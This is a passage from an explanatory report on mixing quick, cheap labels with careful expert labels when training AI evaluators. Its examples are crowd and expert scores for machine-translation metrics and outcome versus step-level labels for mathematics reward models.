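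This seems to contradict the mixed regime, but the two experiments differ. Mallen and Belrose trained on weak labels first and good ones afterwards, whereas Banerjee and colleagues combined both kinds in a single run. Banerjee and colleagues also used cheap human preferences, and when two of the researchers checked 50 summary comparisons by hand, they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time. The result is a good reason not to train on two datasets at once, but it doesn't rule out gains from using careful judgements last.

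Training on a small set of human labels can make a model worse. Before any training, Qwen-2.5 7B won 41 per cent of its summary comparisons. After training on 230 human examples it won 20 per cent, and it needed about 6,000 to return to its original win rate. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. The source of the labels also mattered. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes left all three models less helpful than they were without training.

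*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) reports a pattern closer to the mixed regime for sorting news articles in African languages by topic, using simple models with no pretraining. Labelled articles in other languages served as the cheap substitute. With only 25 to 100 labels in the target language, adding these articles helped as much as having several times as many target labels. With more than a few hundred target labels, adding them reduced accuracy.

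### When people do the quick labelling

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) put online workers under time pressure, telling them to spend one to two minutes writing an answer to each of 1,000 instructions and 30 to 60 seconds choosing the better of two answers. The written answers contained obvious errors. For example, one worker who was asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method) described a forest missing from maps.

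The quick comparisons seem to have been more reliable. Ye and colleagues used them to decide whether a model's answer should replace a worker's, then retrained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on the improved answers. The model improved steadily over two rounds of this. With DPO and the same number of comparisons per round, it improved slowly or soon stopped improving.

These results resembled the researchers' simulations in which written answers were unreliable and comparisons were reliable, which suggests that people can still compare ordinary answers fairly easily in under a minute. The researchers don't report results from unhurried workers, so we can't tell how much the time limit reduced accuracy.

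A judgement that takes longer is not always more accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Scoring a document against a detailed list of criteria took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for choosing between two documents. Lawyers choosing between two documents picked the one of higher intended quality 66.9 per cent of the time, while the scores ranked it higher 54.2 per cent of the time.

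But the better documents also tended to be longer. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the weaker document was longer, and estimated that about two thirds of the choices' lead over chance was associated with length. Subtracting that would leave about 56 per cent, close to the figure for the scores. Longer legal analysis may be better, so this doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. Still, a developer who bought the quick choices would risk training a model to be long-winded.

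*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that people judging whether online content was true were right 74.1 per cent of the time when they took more than 34 seconds, and 67.3 per cent of the time when they were faster. By the (2a − 1)² formula, a slower answer is worth about two fast ones, so fast answers would be better value if they cost less than half as much. However, people chose their own pace, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and which items they spent longer on.

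The difference in labelling time can be much larger for images. In *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026), labelling 100 street photographs took 150 hours with exact outlines and 3.6 hours with scribbles. A model trained on 109 hours of scribbles performed about as well as one trained on 4,463 hours of exact outlines. The method relied on a pretrained model to turn the scribbles into outlines.

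### Which items should get the careful label?

A developer can save more by buying careful judgements only where they are likely to improve the model. Mallen and Belrose trained a model on weak labels, then used the high-quality labels on the questions about which it was least certain. This raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent at a budget of $257, but made no difference at the other budgets. The expert labelling also can't start until the first stage of training has finished.

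*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find labels that are probably wrong. A language model first labels every pair of answers, and the reward model learns from those labels. The method keeps labels that the reward model's scores strongly support and reverses those they strongly contradict, without human review. People check pairs that fall in between, and the process repeats with the corrected labels. On two public datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human annotation with 6 to 7 per cent of the human work.

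The method could miss a bias that runs through all the labels. If the language model always rates longer answers higher, the reward model will learn to do the same, and its confident predictions will agree with the biased labels. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the confident labels, but these checks cover less than 0.1 per cent of the data, enough to reveal only a large mismatch.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the item is. It sets the thresholds so that, with high probability, the overall error rate stays below a limit the developer chooses. In the paper's experiments, this cut the cost of annotation by 78.5 per cent.

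Uncertainty is only a rough guide to where a careful label will help. If both the quick reader and the teacher are torn over an essay, two hours of the teacher's time will add little. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, addresses a similar choice: when a language model should reason before labelling an item. It recommends estimating how much reasoning would improve the label, instead of assuming that hard items deserve more effort.

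When the aim is to correct an average, a developer gets the most precise estimate from a fixed number of careful scores by sampling each group of items in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the gap between quick and careful scores. Suppose half the essays are long and half are short, and the gap has a standard deviation of 2 for long essays and 0.5 for short ones. The best split of 200 careful scores is then 160 for long essays and 40 for short ones, which is as precise as 272 scores divided equally.

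Scores chosen this way are no longer a simple random sample, so they have to be weighted. In the example, each short essay has to count four times as much as each long one because it was a quarter as likely to be selected. The weighting works only if every item's chance of selection was known and above zero. The developer also has to learn where the gaps are large. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) recommends labelling a small initial set, then updating the model and the sampling rule after each batch of, for example, 100 labels.

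### A rule for buying labels

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyse how to divide a budget between true labels and cheaper preferences when estimating a quantity such as an average. They prove that some true labels are essential, and that preferences are worth buying only if the information they add justifies their price.

A developer can begin with a pilot in which careful judges label 100 or 200 randomly chosen items that also have quick labels. The pilot shows what each kind of label costs and how often the two agree. For yes/no verdicts, quick labels are worth considering if (2a − 1)², where a is the rate of agreement, is larger than the price of a quick label divided by the price of a careful one. If agreement in a pilot of 100 items is 75 per cent, its standard error is about four points, so a quick label could plausibly be worth anything from 0.17 to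 0.34 of a careful one. That estimate is precise enough to settle the choice when quick labels cost a hundredth as much as careful ones, but not when they cost a quarter as much.

Before buying any quick labels, the developer should train a strong pretrained model on the careful ones alone, because that may be enough. If it isn't, the developer should buy quick labels in batches, retraining after each one, until performance on held-out careful labels levels off. The rest of the budget should go on careful labels, which the model should train on last. If a careful judgement costs only slightly more than a quick one, as when annotators marked passages in answers they had to read anyway, there is no reason to buy the quick one.

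This rule combines results from different settings, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. It also assumes that paying more gets a more careful judgement. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that paid labellers may rely on AI help, so the quality of their labels depends on how the developer pays them. The paper's scheme mixes in test items with known answers and pays labellers a bonus for getting those right, which leaves less of the budget for new labels.

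Finally, the mix of quick and careful judgements that is best for a fixed set of items may not stay best once a model is trained to earn high scores. According to slides about the 2018 project *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, optimising for quick judgements may at first improve a model's scores on slow ones too, but the two will eventually diverge. A developer who trains a model this way therefore needs to reserve some money for careful judgements of its later outputs.

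## What has the scoring of translations shown about mixing crowd ratings with expert annotations?

Machine translation offers one of the largest tests of training on coarse and fine labels together, because researchers have published years of both. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human judgements of translation systems every year. Developers use them to train *metrics*, models that score translations automatically.

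The coarse judgement is *direct assessment*, a single score from 0 to 100 for a translated segment, usually a sentence or short passage. Most raters are not experts. WMT's direct assessments from 2015 to 2023 cover nearly 50 language pairs.

The fine-grained judgements use *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error, name its category and rate its severity. WMT's MQM data begin in 2020 and cover only seven language pairs. WMT has since replaced direct assessment with MQM and a hybrid called *error span annotation* (ESA), in which experts mark errors and give an overall score from 0 to 100. But direct assessments are still the most abundant data for training metrics, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024).

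### From marked errors to a score

A formula turns the marks into a score. In the version proposed in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a minor error adds 1 point and a major error adds 5. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a translation too garbled to mark scores 25. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

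Suppose a translated segment has "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", an awkward phrase and a stray comma. A translator who marks these as a major error, a minor error and a minor punctuation error gives the segment 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. If two colleagues give it 6 and 5, its final score is the average of the three, 5.7.

The score is already coarser than the marks, since five awkward phrases cost as much as one wrong day of the week.

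### How far do crowd scores and expert marking disagree?

Freitag and colleagues had professionals mark errors in ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations from WMT's 2020 contest, including some by human translators. Three professionals marked each segment. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also rated the same translations from 0 to 6, without marking errors.

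The published rankings show how often each kind of rating puts two sets of translations in the same order as MQM. The table gives the number of pairs on which they agree. (One Chinese–English set had no original WMT score.)

| Rating | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT scores, 0 to 100 | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, with one tie |

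On Chinese–English, the WMT scores agreed with MQM no more often than chance. Those scores had been standardised to adjust for strict and lenient raters. The raw scores agreed with MQM on only 9 of the 36 pairs.

Much of the disagreement was about human translations. A professional Chinese–English translation came last by WMT score, behind eight machine systems, but first by MQM. One of the human German translations, by linguists told to paraphrase as much as possible, ranked tenth by WMT score and third by MQM. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. Among the machine systems alone, the WMT scores agree with MQM on about two thirds of the pairs in both languages.

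Besides lack of expertise, thin and uneven coverage was probably part of the problem. The original English–German scores came from researchers and translators, not crowd workers, but WMT had fewer than one usable rating for every two segments and rated different documents for different systems. Crowd workers who rated every segment once agreed with MQM much better than those original scores did. For Chinese–English, the WMT raters compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese text, which may have made them penalise correct but different wording.

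The professionals' ratings from 0 to 6 help to separate the effect of expertise from that of detailed annotation, because the professionals gave them without marking errors. These ratings ranked the systems almost exactly as MQM did. On individual segments, though, they correlated with the MQM scores at only about 0.5 (by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated). An expert's overall rating therefore seems to be enough for comparing systems, where these disagreements average out over thousands of segments. It is less clear that it can replace MQM in training, where the model learns from each segment separately.

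Experts also differed among themselves. The average penalty per segment ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 points among the six English–German translators, and from 3.50 to 6.27 among the six for Chinese–English, although all had similar workloads.

MQM is not very expensive for one system in one language pair. According to the MQM guidelines, having three annotators rate a segment costs about $1. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking takes 951 single ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, which would cost roughly $320 and $1,240 per system at that price. Covering 20 systems in 50 language pairs would cost between $320,000 and $1.2 million on these assumptions, if enough professional translators were available for every pair.

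Almost all the automatic metrics in the 2020 contest agreed with MQM more closely than the WMT human scores did. Even a metric trained on crowd scores can do this, because training averages out the raters' random errors, though not their shared preference for literal translations.

### One encoder with two heads

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, built a metric that both scores a translation and marks its errors. A pretrained *encoder*, a network that turns text into a representation, reads the translation alongside the source text, a human reference translation or both. One head uses the representation to predict a score for the whole segment. The other labels each word or piece of a word as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. The loss is

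(1 − λ) × score loss + λ × marking loss

so λ here is the weight on the finer target. The score loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the human score, and the marking loss is the usual negative logarithm, averaged over the words. Because most words are correct, a model could do well on a plain average by never marking anything, so errors count six to seven times as much as correct words.

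Training had three phases.

| Phase | Labels | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 million direct assessments in 36 language pairs | 0 |
| 2 | About 176,000 MQM samples in 14 language pairs | 0.983 |
| 3 | About 25,000 high-quality MQM samples, each marked by three annotators | 0.055 |

The expert data in phases 2 and 3 also included artificial errors, such as a phrase repeated up to ten times, because serious errors are rare in real data. The researchers chose both values of λ by trial and error. The marking loss matters despite its weight of 0.055 because the two losses have different scales. If the predicted score is off by 0.1 and the marking loss is 0.1, the score contributes 0.945 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0095 to the total and the marking contributes 0.055 × 0.1 = 0.0055.

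xCOMET uses the crowd scores only in phase 1. In the later phases, the target for the score head is calculated from the experts' marks as (25 − penalty)/25. For example, one major and one minor error carry a total penalty of 6, which gives a score of 19/25 = 0.76. xCOMET is therefore trained first on crowd labels, then jointly on two versions of the expert labels.

The larger of two versions, with 10.7 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.432 with expert scores on individual segments, compared with 0.361 for COMET-22, an earlier metric trained on direct assessments. It was much less impressive at marking errors, with an F1 score of 0.280 out of 1 for overlap with the experts' marks, compared with 0.262 for GPT-4 with a few worked examples in the prompt.

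Guerreiro and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between the score head's predictions and a score calculated from the predicted error marks. They suggest that the shared encoder aligns the two tasks. But both heads learned from the same expert marks in phases 2 and 3, so two separate networks would probably have agreed fairly well too.

In experiments with the smaller, 3.5-billion-parameter version, the model with only the score head had an average correlation with expert scores of 0.386 after phase 1, 0.402 after phase 2 and 0.414 after phase 3. The full two-headed model reached 0.421, but its final score is a weighted average that includes the score calculated from the predicted marks. A plain average of the score head's own predictions reached 0.408, slightly below the 0.414 of the model trained without error marking. The improvement came from including the predicted marks in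 the final score, and there is no sign that learning to mark errors improved the score head through the shared representation.

The score target may even have made the marking slightly worse. F1 was 0.285 when phase 2 trained only the marking head, 0.275 when phase 2 trained both heads, and 0.269 after phase 3. These differences are small, but they are in the direction expected from negative transfer.

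All these versions started with phase 1, so we can't tell from comparing them whether a million crowd scores helped the model to mark errors. The nearest evidence is in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), which describes GemSpanEval, a 27-billion-parameter language model trained on expert marks alone. Its average F1 on three language pairs from 2024 was 0.203, practically the same as the 0.205 of the larger version of xCOMET. But GemSpanEval started from a newer and larger model than xCOMET did, which could have made up for the missing crowd scores.

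On Japanese–Chinese, the same language model with no training on expert marks did better than either, at 0.284. Juraska and colleagues attribute this partly to raters' habits, which vary a lot between years and languages. A model trained on earlier marks may learn habits that later raters don't share.

### Crowd first, then both

Google's MetricX metrics predict only a score, and their developers train them in two stages, starting with direct assessments. Expert scores cover few language pairs, and a model that trains only on them in the second stage can lose some of what it learned about the others, an effect known as *catastrophic forgetting*. MetricX-24, one of the three best metrics in WMT's 2024 contest, avoided this by mixing direct assessments with the expert scores in that stage.

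Juraska and colleagues kept that recipe for MetricX-25, which starts from the 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3, and compared it with four alternatives. The table below shows how often each version agreed with human scores about which of two translations of the same segment was better, or whether they were equally good. The first three columns use MQM scores from 2024, and the last averages results over nine language pairs with ESA scores.

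| Training labels | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese | Nine ESA pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd only | 50.41 | 68.51 | 54.48 | 54.72 |
| Expert only | 54.71 | 68.80 | 56.36 | 54.20 |
| Both mixed, one stage | 54.71 | 68.92 | 56.16 | 54.91 |
| Crowd, then expert | 55.40 | 69.11 | 57.90 | 55.00 |
| Crowd, then both mixed | 55.66 | 69.25 | 58.24 | 55.14 |

Replacing crowd scores with expert ones raised English–German accuracy by 4.3 points. Adding the crowd scores back in a single mixed stage made no difference, but training on them first added 0.7 points, and keeping some in the second stage added another 0.3. On Japanese–Chinese, the last two gains were 1.5 and 0.3 points. The crowd scores helped the fine judgement only when the model saw them first. (Two stages may also have given the model more training in total, which the comparison does not separate out.)

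The English–Spanish figures hardly vary, possibly because of ties. If experts found no errors in most of the translations, a metric could score well by rating nearly every pair as equal, and better training would do little to raise its score.

The results differ when the task is to rank whole translation systems. Soft pairwise accuracy, the measure used for this task, also accounts for how certain each ranking is.

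| Training labels | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese | Nine ESA pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd only | 85.62 | 82.13 | 92.62 | 87.65 |
| Expert only | 85.55 | 78.56 | 89.94 | 86.45 |
| Both mixed, one stage | 85.21 | 78.89 | 90.67 | 87.80 |
| Crowd, then expert | 85.91 | 78.12 | 93.64 | 85.74 |
| Crowd, then both mixed | 86.60 | 77.92 | 92.88 | 87.08 |

Training on crowd scores alone beat training on expert scores alone in every column, even though experts supplied the scores being predicted. On English–Spanish, it beat every other method by more than three points. It averaged 86.8 over the three MQM pairs, compared with 84.7 for expert scores alone and 85.8 for the method that Juraska and colleagues chose. A developer who only wanted to know which translation system was better would have had no clear reason to pay for expert annotations.

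One explanation is that the crowd's random errors matter less in an average over many segments. Crowd scores also cover far more languages. The expert training data stopped at 2023 and may have included little or no English–Spanish.

The last column shows the forgetting. Accuracy on the nine ESA pairs fell from 87.65 to 85.74 when training moved from crowd scores to expert scores alone. Mixing crowd scores into the second stage raised it to 87.08, recovering about 70 per cent of the loss. On individual segments, by contrast, accuracy rose slightly at each step.

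Juraska and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. They also used the same 2024 data to decide which saved version of each model to keep, so all the figures are somewhat inflated. Rankings of whole systems are especially unstable because there are few systems to compare, so the researchers gave them less weight. The 4.3-point gain from expert labels on English–German segments is probably real, but the final 0.3 points may be chance.

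### Telling the model which score to predict

A model with a single head would normally predict a score between the crowd's and the experts' for the same translation. MetricX-25 avoids this without a second head by adding a line to each input that states the score type, either "MQM" or "ESA". Because the line is part of the input text, it can affect every later calculation. The same head can then in effect raise the score for literal wording under one label but not the other.

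In the second stage, the developers also put both scores on one scale, so the model has to learn two distributions of scores but only one scale. If the conversion is linear, a crowd score of 80 out of 100 becomes 5 on the MQM scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 25. After the model makes its prediction, the developers convert ESA scores back to the 0–100 scale.

The "ESA" examples in training were direct assessments, because WMT introduced ESA only in 2024 and the researchers kept that year's data for validation. The model therefore predicts roughly the score crowd raters would have given when it is asked for an ESA score, and the test compares this prediction with the experts' scores. This works to the extent that the two groups use the 0–100 scale alike, but the model can also learn any preference the crowd has for literal translations.

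In the one-stage comparison, the mixed model predicted MQM scores about as well as the expert-only model and ESA scores about as well as the crowd-only model. One head can evidently learn both types of score. Juraska and colleagues did not report a mixed model without the score-type line, so it is unclear how much the line contributed.

### A harder test in 2025

Trained metrics had disappointing results in the 2025 contest. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics on 16 language pairs, many of them new to the contest. Experts scored 14 of the pairs with ESA and two with MQM. The table shows average accuracy on the 14 pairs that had human reference translations.

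| Metric | Human scores used in training | Individual segments | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | None | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | None | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| COMET-22 | Crowd | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | Crowd and expert | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4.1, given only instructions | None | 0.489 | 0.849 |

YiSi-1 measures how similar a translation's meaning is to that of the reference, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters. Both did better than MetricX-25, which did no better than the older COMET-22. A second version of MetricX-25, trained always to use the reference, scored 0.539 on segments and 0.727 on systems.

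The organisers call it surprising how well the simple metrics did, and they do not fully explain it. They had deliberately chosen texts that were hard to translate. The segments were fewer and longer, and the translations varied more in quality because there were more languages.

Another part of the explanation is that some translation systems had been optimised against metrics of this kind. To examine this, Lavie and colleagues repeated the ranking of systems on a selected set. Accuracy rose from 0.711 to 0.756 for MetricX-25 and from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22, but barely changed for chrF, from 0.789 to 0.786. Adding expert labels to the training data evidently did not prevent this problem in MetricX-25.

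MetricX-25 did better on the two language pairs without reference translations, English–Italian and English–Maasai, where chrF and YiSi-1 cannot be used. Its segment-level accuracy was 0.514, which put it in the second-best group. But a metric deliberately restricted to the translation, without the source text, scored 0.492. Much of what the trained metrics measure may therefore be whether a text reads well. Lavie and colleagues found that automatic systems were still much worse than people at the finer task of marking errors.

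### What carries over to other judgements

The training order is worth copying when the coarse labels cover kinds of work that the fine ones don't. If a teacher has marked only history essays, while quick readers have rated essays in every subject, training last on the teacher's reports alone could make a model worse at judging chemistry essays. Keeping some of the quick ratings in the final stage takes little effort and helps guard against this. The advice to finish on careful labels assumes that those labels cover everything the model will have to judge.

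The score-type line is equally easy to add, and any language model can take one as input. Putting different labels on one numerical scale is harder to do outside translation. MQM has an agreed formula for turning marked errors into a score, but there is none for a teacher's report on an essay. Two reports could list the same number of errors even though one essay's argument succeeds and the other's fails.

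Translation also has more fine labels than most projects. xCOMET used about 176,000 expert samples in phase 2 and 25,000 in phase 3. Crowd scores might add much more to a project with only a few hundred expert samples than the point or so they added for MetricX-25, but none of these experiments tested that.

Anyone who reads both languages can check a translation against its source in a minute or two, so a crowd worker has a fair chance of noticing a bad error, which a quick reader doesn't have with a false claim that takes hours of research to expose. Even in translation, crowd raters did worst on the best translations. Freitag and colleagues warn that as translation improves, the raters' noise and bias may hide the useful signal in quick ratings.

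## Can labels on final answers teach a model to judge single steps?

A computer can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key at almost no cost, but judging each line of the working takes someone who can do the mathematics. The coarse label on the answer can also conflict with the fine-grained labels on the steps, because a solution with a wrong step sometimes ends with the right answer.

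Training on final answers is called *outcome supervision*, and training on judgements of each step is called *process supervision*. Either can produce a reward model, which scores another model's work. An *outcome reward model* gives a whole solution one score, while a *process reward model* scores every step. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a model during training.

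Early comparisons used human step labels. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained on step labels and those trained on final-answer labels did about equally well on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A year later Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people judge about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and released the labels as PRM800K. This time training on step labels was clearly better, by about 8 per cent according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the results differ because GSM8K problems need fewer steps, which leaves less for step labels to add.

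Since then, most of the work has gone into getting step judgements without paying for them.

### Finishing the solution many times

Wang and colleagues judged each step by repeatedly trying to finish the solution from it, instead of asking a human. A language model, the *completer*, writes several completions from the step, and a program counts how many reach the correct final answer. The step's *soft label* is the share that succeed, and its *hard label* is "correct" if at least one succeeds. The researchers ran eight completions from each step of about 440,000 solutions and trained a process reward model on the hard labels.

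They then had a 70-billion-parameter model write 256 solutions to each test problem and compared ways of choosing among them. Choosing with the process reward model gave the right answer for 93.2 per cent of GSM8K problems and 44.5 per cent of MATH problems. Choosing with an outcome reward model gave it for 91.8 and 40.4 per cent, and taking the most common answer gave it for 88.0 and 39.4 per cent. In training, rewarding a smaller model for each step raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, while rewarding it only for whole solutions raised its accuracy to 31.3 per cent.

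Both reward models got all their information about correctness from the same answer key. The process reward model got more information because a ten-step solution with eight completions per step produces 80 further answers to check, though generating those completions takes more computing time.

### What eight completions measure

Suppose a solution contains a wrong step, but the completer corrects the error and reaches the right answer in three of its eight attempts. The wrong step then gets a soft label of 3/8 = 0.375 and a hard label of "correct". If a step is sound but the problem is so hard that all eight attempts fail later, both labels mark the step as wrong.

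If each completion succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. The table shows this chance for four kinds of step.

| Step | Chance that one completion succeeds | Chance of the hard label "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, easy problem | 0.90 | over 99% |
| Wrong, but easy to recover from | 0.375 | 98% |
| Wrong, and hard to recover from | 0.05 | 34% |
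| Sound, hard problem | 0.05 | 34% |

The last two rows have the same numbers, so no number of completions can distinguish those two steps. Running 64 completions instead of eight would raise both figures to 96 per cent, making the label more accurate for the sound step but less accurate for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels matched theirs 86 per cent of the time with four completions but less often with more, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct.

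A better completer will reach the right answer from more sound steps on hard problems, but it will also recover from more mistakes, so more wrong steps will be labelled correct. These labels are biased as well as noisy, and the direction of the bias depends on how hard the problem is for the completer.

### Reading step scores from an outcome model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that using completions to label steps and then training on those steps takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. It takes less computation to train a model on outcomes and look at what it predicts partway through a solution.

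*AutoPSV* (2024) uses labels on final answers to train a verifier that predicts, from each point in a solution, whether the final answer will be right. If the predicted chance drops sharply after a step, AutoPSV labels that step wrong. It then trains a process reward model on these step labels.

Yuan and colleagues skip the labelling stage. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference, and train the other so that this quantity is high for solutions with right answers and low for the rest:

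solution score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference)

Here β is a constant, which they set to 0.05. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive pieces, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

step reward = β × log(probability of the step under the trained model / probability under the reference)

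where both probabilities take the earlier steps as given. If the trained model finds a step twice as likely as the reference does, the reward is 0.05 × log 2 ≈ 0.035. If it finds the next step a tenth as likely, the reward is about −0.115, and the two steps together score −0.080. No one has labelled a step, and the outcome model serves as the process reward model.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after any step equals

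β × log(average of exp(solution score / β))

where the average covers all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. This always lies between the plain average of the final scores and their maximum, which correspond to the soft and hard labels of *Math-Shepherd*. In effect, the method gets an answer to "how well would this end?" without running any completions.

The proof shows only that the step rewards are consistent with the model's own scores for complete solutions. The equation is an algebraic identity that holds for any two language models, even if one was trained on random labels. The training determines whether those scores are accurate, especially for endings unlike the ones in the training data.

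The researchers trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and used the rewards to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions by three models. Their best version, which used DPO, averaged 50.4 per cent accuracy on MATH, compared with 47.8 per cent for their implementation of *Math-Shepherd* on the same data. AutoPSV and the weakest of their own versions both reached 45.7 per cent. The log-probabilities of the original language model, with none of this training, reached 45.8 per cent, so much of the ability to rank solutions was present before training on outcome labels.

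After outcome training, Yuan and colleagues trained the model further on step labels derived from completions. The average over the nine test settings was 50.1 per cent, against 50.4 without the step labels. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since theirs were noisy and another training method might have used them better. The experiment also included no human step labels, and it only tested whether the model could pick the solution with the right answer.

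### Spreading one label over many steps

A third family of methods starts from a rule relating the labels on single steps to the label on the final answer. The crudest rule gives every step the label of the whole solution. *FreePRM* (2025) begins this way, so if a mistake in step eight of ten makes the final answer wrong, the seven correct steps before it are labelled wrong too. To reduce the effect of these false labels, *FreePRM* lets the model assign some probability to a third option, a "buffer" between correct and incorrect.

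*FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful rule. If a solution counts as correct only when all its steps are correct, its label is the minimum of the step labels (with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong). The model predicts the probability that each step is correct, takes the lowest as its prediction for the solution, and learns from the difference between that and the solution's label. Similar rules cover other tasks. For example, a retrieved passage is relevant if at least one of its sentences is, so its label is the maximum of the sentence labels.

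Under the minimum rule, training on a wrong solution lowers the score of whichever step the model already scores lowest. If the error is in a different step, this reinforces the model's mistake, and only other solutions can correct it. FRACTAL therefore adds weak hints, such as how closely each step resembles the question.

It then turns the predictions into labels that fit the rule. Every step in a correct solution gets a 1. Each step in a wrong solution gets the label with the higher predicted probability, and if that leaves no step marked wrong, the step with the lowest probability of being correct gets a 0. For example, a wrong solution whose steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.95 gets the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1. A final model trains on these labels as if a person had supplied them.

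Makhija and colleagues tested this on PRM800K, which let them compare solution labels with human step labels for the same material. The table shows the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Labels used in training | Result |
|---|---|
| All 663,000 step labels | 0.652 |
| 20% of the step labels | 0.592 |
| 98,000 solution labels, each solution treated as one unit | 0.537 |
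| Solution labels with the minimum rule | 0.562 |
| Solution labels with all of FRACTAL | 0.593 |
| FRACTAL plus 20% of the step labels | 0.599 |

FRACTAL describes its result as 90 per cent of what full step labels achieve. Guessing would score 0.5, and measured as improvement over that, the result is closer to 61 per cent. This is still as good as about 130,000 human step labels, and it only requires checking final answers.

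Adding the solution labels to a fifth of the step labels helped very little. It raised the result from 0.592 to 0.599, which is within the variation between runs. On other tasks, having both kinds of label raised the result from 0.658 to 0.691 for finding the sentences that answer a question. But it lowered the result from 0.773 to 0.662 for finding unsupported sentences in summaries, which is a clear case of negative transfer.

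The models were small, and even with full supervision they performed not far above chance. They also scored each step without seeing the ones before it, a weakness Makhija and colleagues acknowledge. A step such as "so x = 4" can't be judged without the previous line. The experiment is more informative about the value of the rule than about what a strong model could learn from it.

The minimum rule holds only if "correct" means that the whole solution is sound, which an answer key can't establish. When a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, the rule still gives that step the label 1.

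### Which labels teach a model to find errors?

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, ran the most informative comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from each of three sources: completions, a larger language model, and the people who labelled PRM800K.

They tested the results in two ways. In *best-of-8*, the reward model picks one of eight solutions and is scored on whether that solution's answer is right. In *ProcessBench*, it has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model that marks every solution as sound scores zero. The four problem sets below are ordered from easiest to hardest.

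| Source of step labels | Examples | Best-of-8 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Completions (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Larger model's verdicts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
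| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The source of the labels makes little difference on best-of-8, and none of the four beats taking the most common answer, which scores 66.2. On finding errors, the human labels score at least ten points higher than the others, with less than a third the amount of the Qwen data. The human labels covered only MATH problems, but the advantage also held on the two harder collections.

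The model trained on the Qwen completion labels did best of all on GSM8K but badly on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 12 per cent of flawed solutions and wrongly reported an error in 46 per cent of sound ones, compared with 14 per cent for the model trained on human labels. One would expect this if completion labelling often marks sound steps on hard problems as wrong. By contrast, the model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data passed 95 per cent of sound Omni-MATH solutions but found only 4 per cent of the errors.

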